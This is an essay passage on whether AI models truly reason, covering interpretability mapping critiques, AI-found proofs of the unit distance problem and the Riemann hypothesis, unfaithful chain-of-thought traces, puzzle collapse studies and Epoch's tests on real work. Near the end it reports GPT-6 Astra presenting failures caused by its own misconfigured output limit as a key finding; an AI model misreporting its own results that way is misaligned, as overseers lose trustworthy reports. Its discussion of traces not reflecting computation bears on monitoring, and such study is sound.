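Interventions can also mislead. Researchers often don't know where a network stores a variable, so they train a mapping between its activations and the steps of an algorithm they think it follows. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any network can appear to implement almost any algorithm for its task.

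For example, a network should continue "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this checks whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. To test whether a network works this way, researchers take the activations that supposedly encode "the first person is the giver" from another sentence and transplant them into this one. If the network follows the algorithm, it should now answer "Kristi". The share of transplants that produce the algorithm's answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

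The proof assumes, among other things, that the network solves the task, that each layer keeps enough information to distinguish all the inputs, and that each layer's activations can be set to produce any given output. A sufficiently flexible mapping can then use the activations to identify both sentences, compute what the algorithm would answer after the transplant, and choose activations that make the network give that answer. The test succeeds only because the mapping carries out the algorithm. An overly powerful probe can cause the same problem by learning to compute a property itself.

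Sutter and colleagues also showed that this can happen in practice. With a flexible mapping, they reached 100% accuracy on sentences like the one about the mango, using untrained language models with random weights. With linear mappings, they got close to perfect accuracy only on a fully trained model, and the accuracy roughly followed the model's own ability at the task. That makes linear mappings look more trustworthy, but they say they can't formally justify the preference.

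*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a philosophy paper led by Thomas Icard, accepts the theorem but argues that such a mapping explains very little. People who say that a network follows an algorithm usually want to know what it will do next. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two answers are the same. If the child does this by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, the method should also work when arrows replace the faces. A mapping that fits only the cases used to find it gives no reason to expect success on new cases.

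Sutter and colleagues' own results support this reply. Their flexible mapping had low accuracy on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in its training. But the reply wrongly implies that such mappings are always very hard to learn. On a task about matching pairs, that was true of only one of the three algorithms they tried, and flexible mappings for the other two were nearly perfect.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* also cites a case in which a mapping did help with prediction. Huang and others used linear mappings to locate the variables a model used in tasks such as deciding whether a price lies between two others. These variables helped them predict whether the model would still be right after a slight change to the task, such as giving the prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

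Allowing only linear mappings is an incomplete safeguard, because some of them can also connect unrelated features and make one appear to control the other (*Parasite Features*, 2026). In one experiment, the subject's gender appeared to determine whether the verb was singular or plural, which it doesn't do in English. Simpler mappings that only rotate the activations avoid some of these errors, but they miss variables that a network stores in a more complicated way. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions can also leave it unclear where the network stores a variable.

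The objection applies in principle to Othello-GPT, because Li and colleagues used a nonlinear probe to find and edit its representation of the board. But the same kind of probe did badly on an untrained network, so it wasn't powerful enough to compute the board by itself. The edits also worked on boards that no legal game could produce, which were unlike any the probe had trained on. The random networks appeared to solve the mango sentence only with a much more flexible mapping, which failed on new names.

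## What solving new problems shows

The researchers who tested networks on Othello boards and planetary orbits could tell what the networks had missed because they already knew the right answers. In 2026, AI models solved two famous problems whose answers nobody knew. In May, a model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, which had been open for nearly 80 years. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. A model can't look up a proof that nobody has written, but it might find one by relying on correlates, such as which techniques tend to appear with which kinds of problem, without understanding why those techniques work.

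### Points one unit apart

The unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, is to place n points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly 1 apart. A row of points spaced 1 apart gives n − 1 such pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because most points have four neighbours and each pair contains two points.

A grid can do better if its spacing is smaller than 1. With a spacing of 1/5, most points in a large grid have 12 others at distance 1. Four are straight up, down, left and right, and the other eight are 3/5 away in one direction and 4/5 in the other. That makes about 6n pairs. As OpenAI (2026) explains in its announcement, the best known grids of this kind give

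n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards 0 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, and most mathematicians believed him.

OpenAI's model proved him wrong by showing that, for infinitely many values of n, there are arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than 0. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. Even the simple grid's 2n is larger than n^1.014 until n reaches about 3 × 10²¹, so trying small arrangements could hardly have led anyone to the result.

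The model started from the known idea of treating the points of a square grid as Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Factorising in this system reveals the useful distances. For example, 25 equals (3 + 4i)(3 − 4i), which corresponds to the steps of 3/5 and 4/5 in the grid above. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems whose symmetries produce more pairs at distance 1. To prove that suitable systems exist, it used infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory. Specialists in algebraic number theory knew these tools well but were surprised that they had anything to do with points on a plane.

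According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen ran the model, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof, and the paper has no human authors. Mathematicians outside OpenAI also checked the proof. OpenAI had included the problem in a test on a collection of Erdős's problems. It describes the model as general-purpose and not trained specifically for mathematics.

Clever Hans did badly when nobody present knew the answer. Nobody knew the answer here either, and experts usually believed, wrongly, that the conjecture was true. A model that only followed what people had written would therefore have tried to prove it instead of refuting it, so the problem worked like the conflict version of a test question, though nobody had designed it that way. The refutation is much weaker evidence of how reliable the model is, because it was one success in a larger collection of problems,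 and a model could produce it while also writing many convincing but faulty proofs.

### A proof in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely linked to the prime numbers. It states that every zero of the function, apart from some well-understood ones, has a real part of 1/2. If the hypothesis is true, the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be.

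People contributed more to this proof than to the one in May. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, which appeared before outsiders had checked the proof, describes how the two divided the work. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a counterpart to the hypothesis in an easier area of mathematics. Stepanov's method uses calculus, which works there because polynomials have derivatives (that of x³ is 3x²), but whole numbers such as 8 have nothing comparable. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations called theta lifts, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), it suggested the square root of a quantity X in the argument. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps near the end.

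He published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A small piece of code called the kernel does the checking, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. For example, a proof that 12 is even because all multiples of 4 are even must also establish that 12 is a multiple of 4, or the kernel rejects it.

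The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but not that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis, so people had to confirm that. The day after the release, the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. According to the Russian-language report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), all 175,187 modules of the library compiled without errors, and two comparison tools confirmed that its five main theorems matched the intended statements. Zvi's *AI #196* records that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines.

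Lean's kernel accepted the proof, so the proof is correct. But the kernel would have accepted the same file however Claude had arrived at it, so the check is only indirect evidence about Claude. The ideas in the proof came from Alpöge, Claude and the mathematicians whose work they built on.

Alpöge also released the proof before he understood the parts Claude worked out. In a footnote, he admits that he isn't yet an expert in those parts, and that his account of them "might make zero sense". He released only the code because the machine-generated written version ran to more than 250,000 pages.

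### Whether recombination would be enough

A sceptic can accept both proofs but explain them as recombination, in which a model trained on an enormous number of proofs combines familiar steps in new orders until something passes a check. This explanation fits Kambhampati's idea of approximate retrieval.

A model can't find a long proof mainly by checking possible moves. Suppose a proof has 50 steps, with 20 familiar moves available at each. No computer could try all 20⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵, possible sequences. A checker could reject invalid moves early, but most valid moves don't help complete the proof. If training had narrowed the choice to an average of 1.2 moves per step, only about 9,100 sequences would remain, and a computer could easily try them all. These numbers are invented, but success in such a search depends almost entirely on how well the model ranks its options. The two sides disagree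 about what that ranking is based on.

Correlates could guide a model's search for a proof. The model might have learned that class field towers often appear where a proof needs infinitely many number systems, without having learned why the towers provide them. It could then try class field towers because of that association, and the resulting proof would be valid because each of its steps was valid. In principle, learned correlates could lead to valid reasoning that nobody had written down, as long as the process also included a way to tell valid steps from invalid ones.

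Telling valid steps from invalid ones also requires following rules. Lean can do this for a model that has access to it, but Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the unit distance proof didn't involve Lean. The model must therefore have recognised valid steps by itself, at least often enough to finish a long argument. This is hard to explain if the model learned only correlates of validity, because one invalid step can break a proof. A system that got each step right 90% of the time would get all the steps of a 50-step proof right about once in 200 attempts.

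The models' work also looks a lot like that of mathematicians. Alpöge took Stepanov's proof and looked for a way to replace the part that didn't carry over. OpenAI's model took Erdős's grid and replaced the Gaussian integers. Such a replacement has to preserve whatever made the original work, which for the grid was the supply of differences of length 1. Using number fields correctly in such an unfamiliar case is good evidence that the model had the concept, or a large part of it.

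The model's proof introduced no new concepts and used only tools that people had already built, but the same is true of most mathematicians' proofs. Thomas Bloom, one of the mathematicians who wrote a companion paper, asked whether the result had taught them anything new about the problem and answered with "a moderated yes". Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote that it was the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found "exciting in itself" (quoted in Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans*, 2026).

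Researchers could try to resolve the remaining doubt by changing the problem. Mathematicians have proved that for most unusual definitions of distance, Erdős's conjecture holds in a certain sense. A model that had only learned to associate number fields with this kind of problem might try the same construction and claim another counterexample. If it had learned why the construction works, it should notice that the necessary symmetries are missing. The researchers would need to choose cases that the model hadn't read about.

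### What the written steps do

The leading companies haven't released the raw chains of thought, also called traces, from their reasoning models, so outside researchers can't read them to find out how a model reached its answer. Bubeck recommends reading the chain of thought that OpenAI published for the unit distance proof, but according to Quanta Magazine, that text is a summary that two human experts rewrote with the help of another OpenAI model.

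Even a raw trace might not be much help. The article describes three experiments that cast doubt on traces:

- In 2024, researchers at New York University, including William Merrill, found that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought.
- In 2025, Kambhampati's group replaced a model's correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task didn't fall. A model that they had trained only on correct traces still sometimes wrote an invalid one and then gave the right solution.
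- Also in 2025, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that 30% to 60% of the steps written by leading open models had very little effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Removing half of the steps hardly reduced accuracy.

Dots can help because every extra token gives the network another position at which to calculate, and attention lets later positions use the results. When a model writes "15", the number also becomes an input that the whole network can work on from the first layer. A row of identical dots can't pass on an intermediate result in this way. Dots should therefore help most when the network can do the parts of a calculation side by side, and much less when each part depends on the one before. Most steps in a long proof depend on earlier ones, so its trace probably has to carry information, though not necessarily the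 information an English reader would take from it.

The figure of 30% to 60% also needs care, because a step can serve a purpose even if deleting it doesn't change the answer. Suppose a model writes "6 + 9 is 15, carry the 1" twice. Deleting either sentence changes nothing because the other remains. Deleting a check may not change the answer either. If a model has correctly added 36 and 59, the line "95 − 59 = 36, so that's right" has no effect, but the same check would have exposed the error if the model had written 85. Some of the steps that seem idle may be padding, but others may be duplicates or checks like these.

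A wrong explanation doesn't show that the model computed the answer in an invalid way. Claude's explanation of how it had added 36 and 59 was wrong, but its calculation was sound. Some of the models that Zhao and colleagues trained on letter puzzles also gave right answers with wrong steps, probably because of a coincidence in the puzzles. Only Claude had a method that would work on other problems, and a reader couldn't tell that from what the models wrote.

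These experiments do provide evidence against treating a trace as proof that a model reasoned as a person would. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, doubts that reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to write faithful traces. Reinforcement learning rewards a right answer whether or not the trace leading to it describes what the model did.

A valid proof contains every inference its conclusion depends on, whereas an answer such as "95" doesn't show how the model reached it. Even if the model found the proof by generating text that helped it recall the steps, those steps still justify the conclusion, and other people can follow and reuse them. But the proof's validity doesn't establish that the model found it by sound reasoning.

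### "The Illusion of Thinking"

"The Illusion of Thinking", a 2025 paper by researchers at Apple, became the best-known evidence against reasoning models. The researchers tested models on puzzles that they could make harder by lengthening the solution without changing its principle. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved the easier puzzles, but the paper reported a "complete accuracy collapse" beyond a certain size.

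A sudden collapse seems to show that a model never had the method. But a model that had the method and occasionally slipped would collapse too. This table assumes that a solver gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others:

| Discs | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

The solver uses the same method in every row. If it had a 1% chance of error on each move, its chance of a perfect solution would be only 28% at seven discs. Few people could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake either, but they could notice the mistake and go back, or write a short program to produce the moves.

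An early reply by Alex Lawsen argued that the test was at fault. For the largest towers, the full list of moves was longer than the models were allowed to write, and some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. These are serious criticisms of the hardest puzzles, but they don't explain failures at ten discs, where 1,023 short moves fit easily within the limit.

Bubeck went further and called the Apple results "wrong", blaming a training quirk that models since GPT-5.5 no longer have. He told Quanta Magazine that revisiting the results would be interesting, but the article cites no retest. Running the same puzzles on current models would take few resources and would show whether the collapse has disappeared or only moved to larger puzzles, as Kambhampati would expect.

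Tal Linzen's laboratory at New York University published findings similar to Apple's, and other researchers reported that reasoning models can fail even when they have the necessary algorithm and enough room to carry it out. Linzen told the magazine that people want a system to be able to "apply an algorithm reliably", whether or not anyone calls it reasoning. His focus on reliability seems right, because the puzzles are good evidence that the models of 2025 carried out long procedures unreliably, but weaker evidence that those models had no procedure at all.

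These failures still matter despite the new proofs. A research proof requires a good idea and a chain of careful steps, whereas a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle requires thousands of steps but no ideas. A mathematician could be excellent at research proofs and still do very badly at the puzzle without a pencil.

### Work that no computer can check

Proofs and puzzles have definite right answers, which researchers can use to train models and to catch their mistakes, but most work has no such answers. The research group Epoch AI therefore gave models tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees.

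In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (October 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the task requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that took judgment. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it. However, it had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt.

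In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including newer versions of both, and none met the employee standard.

In the October tests, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could carry out, so these failures don't show that they had no good ideas. The results are also hard to compare with the proofs, because an internal OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, while Epoch tested publicly available models. A model may also fall short of a demanding employer's standard for many reasons besides lacking a concept. Fable 5.1, for instance, produced a graph that was too cluttered to read easily.

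One of the October failures is more revealing. When GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. It had mistaken a symptom that often accompanies inability for inability itself. Lawsen had accused Apple's researchers of much the same mistake, so it isn't unique to machines. But a careful researcher who saw that many empty results would first look for a fault in the set-up, and the number of empty results alone was no reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

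Melanie Mitchell accepts that people don't always need to know how a system works. Her example is AlphaFold, which relies on what she calls "incredibly complex statistical associations". Nobody knows what they are, but they seem to work, and scientists can check the predictions. She still wants models to give the right answer for the right reason, "so you can trust these things", including in fields where a computer can't verify the result. Lean would have caught a false step in the Riemann proof, but no similar tool would have caught Astra's false finding, so someone at Epoch had to notice that the limit was too low.
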